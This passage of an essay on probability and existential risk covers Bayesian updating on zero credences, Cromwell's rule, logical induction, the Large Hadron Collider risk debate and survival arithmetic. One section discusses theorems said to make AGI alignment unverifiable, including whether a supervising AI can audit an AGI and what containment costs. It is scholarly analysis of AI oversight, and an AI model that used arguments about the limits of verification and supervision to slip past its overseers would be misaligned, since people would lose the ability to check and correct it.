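Yudkowsky's position in 2008 fell between these camps. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, which he wrote after a dispute about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, he accepts the Dutch book argument in full. Suppose someone is offered choices between a prize if a ball lands in a certain square and a prize if a die shows six. If their choices fit no consistent probabilities, they will accept some combination of bets that is bound to lose. But Yudkowsky says a fielder who wants to catch the ball should run and put his hand up rather than work out a probability for every square. He expects people to be vulnerable to Dutch books anyway, because they lack the computing power to avoid them, and he thinks catching the ball matters more.

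His practical rule is that "Numbers should come from numbers." A count is worth using where one exists, since almost any numerical basis is better than a vague feeling. Calling a feeling "one in a thousand" does not mean that such things will happen to you once in a thousand times. He allows that putting a number on a feeling can expose mistakes, such as thinking a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts, but numbers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

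He gives an example in which two respectable ways of finding his own credence give different answers. He would worry more about a device with a one in a billion chance of destroying the world than about a device that would destroy it if the God of the Bible existed. By the method of comparison, he therefore gives God less than one chance in a billion. Yet he doesn't believe he could make a billion equally bold statements and be wrong only once. He won't change either answer merely to make them match, and says he will wait until he can see which change would make him more accurate.

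Karnofsky is more hopeful about turning intuitions into probabilities. He reports that most people start out badly overconfident but can become well calibrated surprisingly quickly with training. This weakens Yudkowsky's advice for questions about next year's elections, but barely weakens it for extinction, because forecasters can't learn from their mistakes there as they can with elections.

Even there, the rule is harder to follow than it sounds. The estimates of 1 in 10,000 from mammal species and 22% from civilisations both come from numbers, but someone still has to judge, without numbers, which one applies to us. Yudkowsky did not always follow the rule himself, as his 2011 estimate of "easily larger than 10%" did not come from counting anything.

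## The difference between zero and very low

Yudkowsky's only firm claim in 2008 about the size of the chance was that it isn't zero. Even one in a trillion would fit that claim, but a person who gives a statement those odds can still learn that it is true, which is impossible for someone who gives it no chance at all.

### Why a zero never moves

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a credence in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

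P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the credence beforehand, P(E given H) is how strongly the person expected the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is how strongly she expected it all things considered. If P(H) is 0, the result is 0 whatever the evidence. (If she gave the evidence itself no chance either, the formula becomes 0/0 and has no answer.)

Maria and Tom both doubt that a workable design for a Friendly AI exists. Maria gives it one chance in a million and Tom gives it none. Researchers then publish a result that is 10,000 times more likely if a design exists than if none does. Maria's credence rises to about 1%, and a second independent result of the same strength raises it to about 99%. Tom's credence stays at 0, so he has to attribute both results to error or luck. He would have to do the same even if someone built the machine and it ran well for a century.

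The arithmetic is easier with odds, p/(1−p), because evidence multiplies them. Maria's odds went up by a factor of 10,000 each time. With log odds, the logarithm of the odds, independent pieces of evidence add instead. Log odds are commonly measured in decibels, with a tenfold increase in the odds adding 10 decibels.

| Credence | Log odds in decibels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | −9.5 |
| 1% | −20 |
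| One in a million | −60 |
| One in a billion | −90 |
| 0 | minus infinity |

Maria therefore needs 60 decibels of evidence, a factor of a million, to reach even odds. No finite amount would do for Tom.

In a 2010 online debate about Yudkowsky's chances, one participant described a machine that makes the differences between small probabilities easier to feel. It always prints 1 if a certain religion is true, and otherwise prints 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each 1 doubles the odds that the religion is true, adding about 3 decibels. Somebody who starts at one in a million should reach even odds after 20 ones in a row, and somebody who starts at one in a billion should need 30. A person who would feel uneasy after ten ones probably never believed the probability was as low as one in a billion.

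### Cromwell's rule

The British statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving even the theory that the moon consists of green cheese a chance of one in a million, because someone who started at zero would have to stay there even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of cheese.

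This advice resembles what philosophers call regularity, the principle that every genuine possibility should have a probability above 0. Yudkowsky went further in his January 2008 essay "0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities". He pointed out that 0 and 1 correspond to minus and plus infinity on the log-odds scale, which no finite amount of evidence can reach. He therefore preferred to exclude both from the set of probabilities.

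Taken literally, the claim that 0 and 1 are not probabilities conflicts with the standard axioms of probability. Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 give probability 1 to the set of all outcomes. "Rain or no rain" has probability 1, and "rain and no rain" has probability 0. Yudkowsky admitted that without 0 and 1, mathematicians would have to rederive theorems that rely on the probabilities of all possibilities adding up to 1. He answered that nobody is infinitely certain that a real die will show a number from one to six, because it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. This is a fair point about dice, but it doesn't contradict the axioms. The six faces have a total probability of 1 within the usual model of a die, and a person can be slightly unsure whether that model fits a real die.

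Ordinary use of Bayes' rule also produces certainties. A person who reads "38°" on a thermometer and updates on it now gives that reading probability 1, and by the same rule she can never take it back, even if she later suspects that she misread it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey repaired this in 1965. If she is only 95% sure of the reading E, her new credence in H is

0.95 × P(H given E) + 0.05 × P(H given not-E),

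so she can learn from evidence without becoming certain of it.

A more serious objection to regularity involves a dart with an infinitely sharp tip that is equally likely to hit any point on the board. If each point had a probability of one in a trillion, two trillion points would have a combined probability of 2, but a probability can't be greater than 1. Any other positive number leads to the same problem, so every point must have probability 0, even though the dart will hit one of them.

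Some defenders of regularity give each point an infinitesimal probability, which is larger than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against this in 2007. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and let p be the probability that it always lands heads. The probability that every toss after the first lands heads should also be p, since those tosses are also an endless run. But for every toss to land heads, the first must land heads, with probability ½, and so must all the rest, with probability p. So p = ½ × p. The only solution is p = 0, so p cannot be infinitesimal.

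An event of probability 0 can happen, as when a dart hits one exact point on a board, but such examples need infinitely many possible outcomes. They are a poor reason to give probability 0 to "humanity survives to 2100" or "someone builds a Friendly AI", which are broad events, more like the dart hitting the left half of the board. "Humanity survives for ever" is more like a coin landing heads on every toss in an endless series, and on some assumptions its probability is 0.

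### Four meanings of "impossible"

People who give Friendly AI no chance usually do so because they think it is impossible, a word with at least four meanings.

A task can be impossible because it is contradictory. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can use a ruler and compass to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, because doing so would contradict the properties of π. A task can also go against physical law, like building a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in. It might break no law but still be beyond human ability, because people lack the intelligence, time or resources. Or people may have no known method for it, which is how Yudkowsky used the word "impossible".

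A proof that a claim is contradictory justifies giving it a credence of 0, if one has understood the proof. If the claim instead violates a physical law, 0 is justified only if the law is correct. Physicists have revised laws before, so a careful person would give the claim a very small probability. Being unable to do something, or not knowing how, doesn't justify 0, because abilities grow and people find new methods.

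The lack of a known method is weak evidence by itself about whether something is possible, as two French cases show. In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining attempts to square the circle. It had only a long record of failures to go on, but that was enough for a very low credence, and Lindemann proved the task impossible 107 years later. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande told the French Academy that a hot-air balloon was impossible, and the Montgolfier brothers flew one less than a year later. Stories like Lalande's are popular as warnings against overconfidence, but they are a biased sample, because few people collect cases where experts correctly dismissed an idea, such as perpetual motion machines.

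Assigning a probability of zero to building a Friendly AI would therefore require a proof that the idea is contradictory, or at least that it breaks a law of physics. Some computer scientists think they have something close to a proof that it is contradictory.

### Theorems about every program

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that people will not be able to control a superintelligence, in part because they cannot verify one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, credits him with introducing the term "unverifiability" in a broad and informal sense in 2017, and tries to turn it into mathematics. ("Alignment" is the current word for making an AI act as people intend, and AGI is an AI with general rather than specialised abilities.)

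His main tool is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, rather than what their code looks like. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

To sketch the proof, suppose you had a perfect checker for the property "never launches a missile". You could use it to find out whether any given calculation ever finishes. You would write a program that runs the calculation and, if it finishes, launches a missile, then give the program to the checker without running it. The program is safe exactly when the calculation never finishes, so your checker would solve the halting problem, the task of telling for every program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

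Gumbau Mezquita attributes to Melo and colleagues the proposal to check all of a computer's states, which is possible in principle because real computers are finite. In 2025 they argued for restricting AGI to finite systems that always halt. He responds with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. The theorem does not rule out checking one particular finite machine, although the check may take far too long to be useful.

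This concession supports most of the optimist's case. The builders of a Friendly AI have to verify only their own system, and they can choose a design that is easy to verify. Programmers already do this on a small scale. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, did not prevent this, because the team had to check only one program rather than every program.

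Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will remain safe after its next rewrite. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can be permanently certified as safe, and that such systems are narrow and no longer general.

The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Consider a program with a core that can compute anything and may rewrite itself without limit, inside a fixed shell that doubles every whole number the core produces. However the core changes, the program releases only even numbers, which can be proved in one line. The program is still general, since a reader can recover the core's answers by halving them. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that a fixed shell limits how the system may rewrite itself, and he does count such limits among the sacrifices that containment requires. But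 that would show only that safety requires sacrifices, which is a weaker claim than that safety is impossible. Friendly AI is hard because nobody can write a shell that guarantees outputs are good for people, as one can for even numbers.

He also argues that a supervising AI can't do the job, because a supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI and so needs its own supervisor. This is plausible if the supervisor has to work out by itself whether the system is safe, but less so if the system has to supply a proof, because a simple program can check a proof that took great intelligence to find.

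Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects more results of this type. Agarwal showed in 2026 that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple neural networks, so the running time of every known method explodes in the worst cases. He also showed that no finite set of tests can in general certify good behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide during operation whether an action will cause harm. Großmann concludes that alignment "is not solvable", but he notes that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The word "solvable" in his title refers to a general guarantee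 across open-ended conditions.

Part of his case is about human values rather than computation. He argues that these values differ between people, change over time, and may change because of the AI systems themselves, so designers have no fixed target. This makes it even harder to write a test of success for Friendly AI, but it doesn't support a probability of 0.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the boldest claim, "A Proof of Logical Impossibility". One of its theorems is that safe policies have measure zero, where a policy is a complete rule for what the AI does in each situation. The number ½ also has measure zero among the numbers between 0 and 1, so a random draw has probability 0 of hitting it exactly, but anyone who wants ½ can write it down. The theorem would give safe AI a probability of zero only if engineers picked policies at random. Tolerating a small error also makes more policies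 acceptable. In the number example, the numbers within a thousandth of ½ do not have measure zero.

All of these results allow for an AI that is safe even though nobody can prove it. People trust surgeons and pilots without a proof. A Friendly AI that its builders could not verify would be reckless to switch on, and Yudkowsky would have objected, but it would still make "someone builds a Friendly AI" true. The theorems are a problem for anyone who hopes to build a powerful system by whatever means and certify it afterwards. They justify somewhat lowering the probability that someone builds a Friendly AI, but not setting it to 0.

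### How an open mathematical question can have a number

A workable design may be impossible even if no one has proved that it is, and whether it is possible is already fixed. Strict coherence would then allow only a credence of 0 or 1, as with the unproved theorem in the betting argument.

Some digits of π are so far along that no computer has reached them. Any such digit either is a 7 or isn't, but a person who must bet on it before anyone calculates it should still give a 7 one chance in ten, since she knows of no pattern in the digits that would favour it. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. More thinking can remove it in principle, but often no one can do enough. Yudkowsky writes in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* that, on a standard assumption in computer science, some updates are too hard even for a superintelligence, although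 the probabilities would be well defined if anyone could calculate them.

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors made the idea precise in "Logical Induction" (2016), a paper from Yudkowsky's institute. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true. Every day a theorem prover settles a few more statements and the market sets new prices, which serve as credences. They call a pricing method a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum, and they construct such a method.

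One consequence is a property called non-dogmatism. If a statement has no disproof, its price does not fall towards 0 in the long run, and if it has no proof, its price does not rise towards 1. To see why, suppose the price of a share did fall towards 0 without a disproof. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. She would never spend more than $1 in total, but she would collect an unlimited number of shares, any of which may still pay $1. By definition, she would have beaten the market, which a logical inductor does not allow.

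This is a form of Cromwell's rule for mathematics, and it follows from a requirement about trading rather than from a preference for open-mindedness. The price can still be tiny. The paper proves a minimum for the long-run price, but this minimum halves with every extra bit in the shortest description of the statement, so a statement that takes 100 bits to describe could end up near one in 10³⁰. The guarantee also concerns the long run, and the method is far too slow to use. The paper therefore explains how "a workable design exists" can have a credence strictly between 0 and 1, but nobody can use it to calculate that credence.

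### One in a billion

The 2010 debate began when a critic trained in pure mathematics put Yudkowsky's chance of "succeeding in playing a critical role" on his Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky answered that he wished the laws of argument let him declare that the critic had blown himself up.

Another reader supposed a 10% chance that the world could build AGI within a few decades, a 1% chance that a team of supergeniuses could then make the Friendly kind first, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would assemble such a team. The product is one in 10,000. The critic might have had a better model, but he couldn't be sure of it. If he gave his own figure a 90% chance of being right and this crude calculation a 10% chance, his overall credence would be about one in 100,000. To keep his overall credence below one in a billion, he would have to give the crude calculation less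 than one chance in 100,000 of being about right.

Another reader assumed a 1% chance of AGI in the near future, with ten critical roles assigned at random among qualified people. For Yudkowsky's chance of filling one of those roles to be as low as one in a billion, there would have to be 100 million people as qualified as he is. The reader estimated that 3.3 million people work in all computing and mathematical occupations, and guessed that one in a hundred of them had heard of Friendly AI. Those figures put his chance at about three in a million.

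The critic objected that talent varies by many orders of magnitude, so a random draw is a bad model, and that someone might build an unfriendly AI first. His best evidence was that he could name only two people without a doctorate in mathematics or a related field who had produced memorable mathematics in about seventy years. This is a good reason for a low probability, but hardly for one in a billion. Even if ten million amateurs had tried in that time, two successes would be a rate of one in five million, which is 200 times higher than one in a billion. He would have to attribute the remaining factor of 200 to the extra difficulty of Friendly AI, and be very sure of it.

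They also had different events in mind. One reader pointed out that on one interpretation the probability was 1, because Yudkowsky was already the main researcher on the project. The critic wrote the next month, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, that he had meant only an attempt by Yudkowsky and at most a dozen collaborators to build a self-improving Friendly AI on their own. He was excluding Yudkowsky's advocacy, which he thought might be valuable, and he conceded that he should have made a more precise claim to avoid looking overconfident. The argument from a mixture of models applies equally well to this narrower event, though it is certainly less likely than the broad one.

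### Twenty-seven copies of *War and Peace*

Scott Alexander later argued vividly against such numbers. A research group had published an online calculator for AI risk, and the lowest probability it offered for dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%. Some people complained that they needed lower options, and one put the chance of even human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million or less.

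Alexander pointed out that someone whose confidence matches her accuracy should be able to make a million similar predictions with that confidence and be wrong only about one time. At 25 predictions a page, a book as long as *War and Peace* would hold 37,500, so a million would fill about 27 such books. Few people would trust themselves to write 27 volumes about the next century of technology with only one mistake.

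He also showed that anyone who gives an event a low probability must give every route to it a probability at least as low. If there is a 10% chance that most of the difficulty of building a human-level mind is in reaching the level of a rat's brain, and a 10% chance that researchers get that far this century, this route alone gives human-level AI a chance of about one in a hundred. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has to reject this route almost completely, and has to reject routes she hasn't considered just as firmly.

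But people can easily make a million confident predictions about a lottery. With a million tickets and one winner, Alexander could say of each holder that this person will not win, and he would be wrong exactly once. Each holder's probability of winning is low because the lottery has a million equally likely outcomes, only one of which can happen. A participant in the 2010 debate made a similar point about the machine that prints ones. Suppose the religion comes in a trillion versions with slightly different holy books, at most one of them true, and someone tests a version at random. A run of 30 ones is still about a thousand times more likely to be a fluke than a sign of the true version.

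Counting alternatives can easily produce a misleadingly low probability, because the result is only as reliable as the reasons for treating the alternatives as equally likely. About 150 million Americans were eligible for the presidency when Hillary Clinton was running, but Alexander notes that this did not make her chance one in 150 million. Polls showed that she was far more likely to win than almost anyone else who was eligible.

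Long records can support low numbers too. Alexander supposes that 5,000 great theorems have each stood for 200 years under heavy scrutiny and that nobody has overturned any of them. That is a million theorem-years without a failure, which supports a yearly risk of around one in a million for a theorem like Pythagoras's, but not one in a trillion. A model can also produce a probability far lower than the evidence supports. Alexander describes investment bankers whose model gave their trading strategy one chance in 10¹³⁵ of missing its targets within a year. That figure did not include the chance that the model was wrong, and the strategy missed its targets soon afterward because of the financial crisis.

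### Are most claims about the far future very unlikely?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), by contrast, argues in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that ambitious claims about the future should get a trivial credence by default. He complains that their defenders often ask only for a "nontrivial" credence, such as 1%, without offering new evidence. He invents the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says that he would happily give it less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. At most one of the countless competing hypotheses of this kind can be true, so most of them must have very low probabilities.

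Thorstad's main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The versions that matter for very large estimates of future value combine four claims: the risk this century is perhaps 10–20%, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low for a million or a billion years. Thorstad finds it far from obvious that the four claims together should be given a probability of 1%, and equally unclear that they should be given one in 100,000 or one in 10¹⁵.

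Thorstad is right that the probabilities of competing hypotheses have to share a total of 1. That limits their average, but one of them can still have most of the total, as Clinton did among the 150 million. Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps is more informative. If each has one chance in ten given the ones before it, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. For that chance to be one in 10¹⁵, each step would need odds of about one in 5,600 on average, which is hard to defend for the claim that risk will fall within a few centuries. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose argument Thorstad was criticising, replied in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. He also denied that the carols are remotely as credible as the time of perils. Both agree that the dispute depends on how plausible the claims are, so neither demanding a "nontrivial"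 number nor defaulting to a trivial one can settle it alone.

### A lottery that could end the world

*When (Not) to Use Probabilities* describes a conflict similar to the one between Yudkowsky's two credences about God, this time about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Yudkowsky would be much more alarmed by a lottery device with a one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the start of the collider, which suggests that his credence in disaster is below one in a million. Alexander's test puts that credence above one in a million, because Yudkowsky doubted that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

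The two tests may measure different things. Someone who writes a million equally confident statements will mostly be wrong about the ones that didn't deserve that confidence. Her error rate is then an average over strong and weak statements, and the statement about the collider may be one of the strong ones. It has unusual support, because cosmic rays have been striking planets and stars with even more energy for billions of years. That evidence would support a low figure whether or not anyone felt alarmed. Alarm itself is a crude measure of risk, because few people could feel the difference between a one-in-a-million device and a one-in-a-billion device, though the second is a thousand times safer. The comparison with the lottery device is therefore no good reason to trust a figure that only alarm supports.

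### Surviving for ever

Suppose that humanity has a one-in-six chance of dying out in each century it reaches. (In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe, rather than extinction alone, in the next hundred years.) The chance of surviving ten centuries is then (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The chance of surviving fifty is about one in 9,000, and the probability approaches 0 as the number of centuries grows.

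Now suppose that the risk halves each century, from 1/6 to 1/12 to 1/24 and so on. The chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/12) × (1 − 1/24) × …,

which comes to about 70%. Most of the danger lies in the early centuries, and anyone who gets through those is likely to last.

It isn't enough for the risk to fall. It has to fall fast enough for the risks of all future centuries to have a finite sum:

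| Risk in successive centuries | Sum of the risks | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 1,000 centuries | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, … | infinite | 16% | less than one in 10⁷⁹ | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, … | infinite | 33% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/24, 1/54, … (1/6 divided by 1, 4, 9, …) | about 0.27 | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, … | 1/3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the risk of extinction is 1/6 in the first century, 1/7 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, it falls towards 0, but humanity still eventually dies out with probability 1. The chance of surviving N centuries is the product of the first N terms of 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 and so on, which simplifies to 5/(N + 5) and approaches 0 as N grows.

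The general condition has a short proof. For any risk r, the chance of survival 1 − r is at most e^(−r), so the chance of surviving many centuries is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of their risks. If S grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to 0. If S stays below some finite limit, then after some century the remaining risks add up to less than a half. The chance of at least one disaster is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of surviving all the remaining centuries is more than a half. Only finitely many centuries come before them, and as long as none of those is certain to be fatal, the overall chance stays above 0.

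The same arithmetic shows how far the risk must fall after the time of perils. If it falls by four orders of magnitude, from 1/6 a century to about one in 60,000, humanity has an 85% chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries. If it falls by five orders of magnitude, the chance of lasting a billion years is still less than one in ten million. An even chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of about one in 14 million a century, a reduction of more than six orders of magnitude. Thorstad's "a million or a billion years" therefore covers two very different hypotheses, and the billion-year one needs a larger drop than he describes.

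The 0 for survival under a constant risk, like the 0 for an endless run of heads, follows from the model, so a person who is unsure of the model should not adopt it as her credence. If she gives the constant risk nine chances in ten and the halving risk one in ten, her credence that humanity will survive forever is 7%. If humanity survives ten centuries, and she can treat that as ordinary evidence (some philosophers doubt that survivors can), Bayes' rule raises her credence in the halving risk from 10% to about 33%. Someone certain of the constant risk would still expect each century to be as dangerous as the last, even after a million years.

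## Unknown unknowns and unstable estimates

The bankers' figure of one chance in 10¹³⁵ left out the possibility that their model was wrong. Estimates of human survival have the same weakness, because they cover only the dangers and remedies that somebody thought to include.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A be the statement that an argument about its probability is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so

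P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A).

The probability that two statements are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

A safety calculation gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, possible flaws add a one in a million chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about a thousand times the calculated figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

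The correction matters most when the calculated probability is extreme. It would hardly change an estimate of 10%, but it would raise a tiny chance of extinction and lower one of 99.9999%.

### One in a thousand, twice

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky objects to an argument of this form that he heard at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. As *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* reports it, the speaker gave a probability of at least one in a thousand that the physicists who had declared the Large Hadron Collider safe were wrong in their theory, model or calculations. He gave another one in a thousand, at least, to the collider destroying the world if they were wrong. The product is one in a million, and the total stays near there however safe the physics makes the machine look:

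| Risk if the physics is right | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| One in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| One in 10⁴⁰ | 1.000 in a million |

The figure in the last row comes from Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety paper on black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke at Oxford of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, although physicists had not published any such number.

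Retraction rates are some evidence for the first "one in a thousand". Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than biologists, but a paper can also be badly wrong and never be retracted. An earlier safety argument, for a collider at Brookhaven in New York, needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

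Critics did find a flaw in the case for that collider. Its defenders had pointed out that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in a universe where such collisions usually destroy planets, any survivors would find their own planet intact. They corrected for this effect and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

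So a safety argument can fail even though its conclusion is true, and this makes the second "one in a thousand" much harder to defend. If someone gives a bad proof that a new kettle won't destroy the world, the kettle is still safe. When an argument fails, people should go back to roughly what they would have believed without it, which for most machines is that disaster is very unlikely. But errors can also hide the danger that people are trying to measure. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had neglected reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb produced 15 megatons, with fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

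Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to give this term for the Large Hadron Collider, so they ask how low it would have to be. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths in return for running the machine. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the term must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They offer these numbers only as an illustration, but they found no plausible combination that would meet the limit without significant further argument. A defender could point out that no earlier accelerator harmed the planet, although physicists build each new one to create conditions that the others could not.

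By the same reasoning, it seems wrong to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They reply that holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly suggested that the collider might produce knowledge that later prevents a catastrophe. If that is as likely as the collider causing a disaster, the one-in-a-million risk of disaster is no reason to leave the machine off.

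### Could another paper lower the number?

Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have objected to the speaker's reasoning about uncertainty if it had not included figures. He thought the figures made guesses seem authoritative and wrongly suggested that a little more analysis could make the collider acceptable. Once you admit that the analysis may be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen if it were, he wrote, "there is no possible physics paper that can ever get rid of it". He would rather have debated a general rule against experiments whose safety is not absolutely certain, because people would then remember more of the consequences and relevant history.

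His claim is too strong if the new paper offers an independent argument. Suppose two arguments for safety each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in the other more likely. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Multiplying this by the one in a thousand chance of disaster gives one in a billion, so the second paper has reduced the risk from error by a factor of a thousand.

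But arguments in physics are seldom independent. Suppose both papers use a theory that has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake. The chance that both fail is then at least one in 10,000, and the risk can't fall below one in ten million however many papers physicists base on that theory. A good paper can still reduce doubt a great deal, though Yudkowsky was right that some always remains.

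The safety paper that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings combines three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. First, several physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the Earth would already have captured similar black holes made by cosmic rays, with no ill effect so far. Third, if it neither evaporated nor stayed charged, and could consume the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

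This history partly supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that the critics would have produced the same numbers whatever physicists had published. Ord and colleagues praise the three-part structure and grant the collider a one in 10,000 chance of error, lower than the one in 1,000 in their general example. But they grant that figure "for the sake of argument" and do not derive it from the three parts. One of Yudkowsky's readers still defended the exercise, arguing that people who guess two factors and multiply them do better than people who guess the product.

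Arguments about AI have been tested far less than arguments about particle collisions, so they are much more likely to contain a flaw. Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, but has a 50% chance of being unsound. The overall chance of extinction is 5.5% if the chance given an unsound argument is 10%, and 25.5% if it is 50%. Most of the total comes from the case in which the argument is unsound, and the argument provides no information about the risk in that case.

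### The hypothesis "something else"

The hypothesis "the argument is wrong" is hard to work with because it doesn't describe any particular way the world could be. Philosophers call such a hypothesis a catch-all, meaning "something not on my list".

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, for a dirty one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is dirty.

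Then it occurs to her that the test strips might be contaminated, in which case all five would be positive whatever was in the food. Standard Bayesian updating can't give this hypothesis any weight. Her first two hypotheses had a total probability of 1, so the third had a probability of zero, and updating never changes a probability of zero.

She could have kept 1% in reserve for "something else". But Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood, the probability of five positive tests if something else is going on, and this depends entirely on what the something else is. With the same 1% reserve, her conclusion about the kitchen could be almost anything:

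| Chance of five positives given "something else" | Resulting credence that the kitchen is dirty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% |

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that people should keep a catch-all but give it no number. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop two versions of this idea. In the "vocal" version, the inspector writes the catch-all's probability and likelihood as unknown symbols. In the "silent" version, she leaves them out and makes every statement conditional on one of her listed hypotheses being true. When she thinks of the contaminated strips, she gives that hypothesis part of the catch-all's probability and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. The new hypothesis has a definite likelihood, so evidence she already had can support it.

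Either version still allows comparisons, so a dirty kitchen remains about three million times more likely than a clean one. But every absolute probability now contains an unknown quantity, including the probability that humanity survives. A forecaster who follows this advice could say that, among the dangers she has listed, engineered pandemics are twice as likely as nuclear war to end humanity, but she could not say how likely humanity is to end.

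If ordinary Bayesians list the true hypothesis at the start, their predictions are guaranteed, under certain conditions, to eventually agree with it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses this guarantee, and presents a revised method that keeps a version of it.

One could try to avoid the problem by listing every hypothesis in advance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) does this by giving each hypothesis a starting probability of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. In theory, this removes the need for a catch-all hypothesis. But no algorithm can compute K for every hypothesis, and a person using the scheme still has to think of a hypothesis before comparing it with the evidence.

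### Expecting a surprise

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson use the term "limited awareness" for failing to consider a possibility that matters to a decision. Sometimes people have forgotten the possibility, and sometimes nobody alive has the concepts needed to think of it. When Icelanders built their first hydropower plant in 1904, they did not consider that burning coal warms the planet, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for their decision. Unknown unknowns can therefore count in a plan's favour as well as against it.

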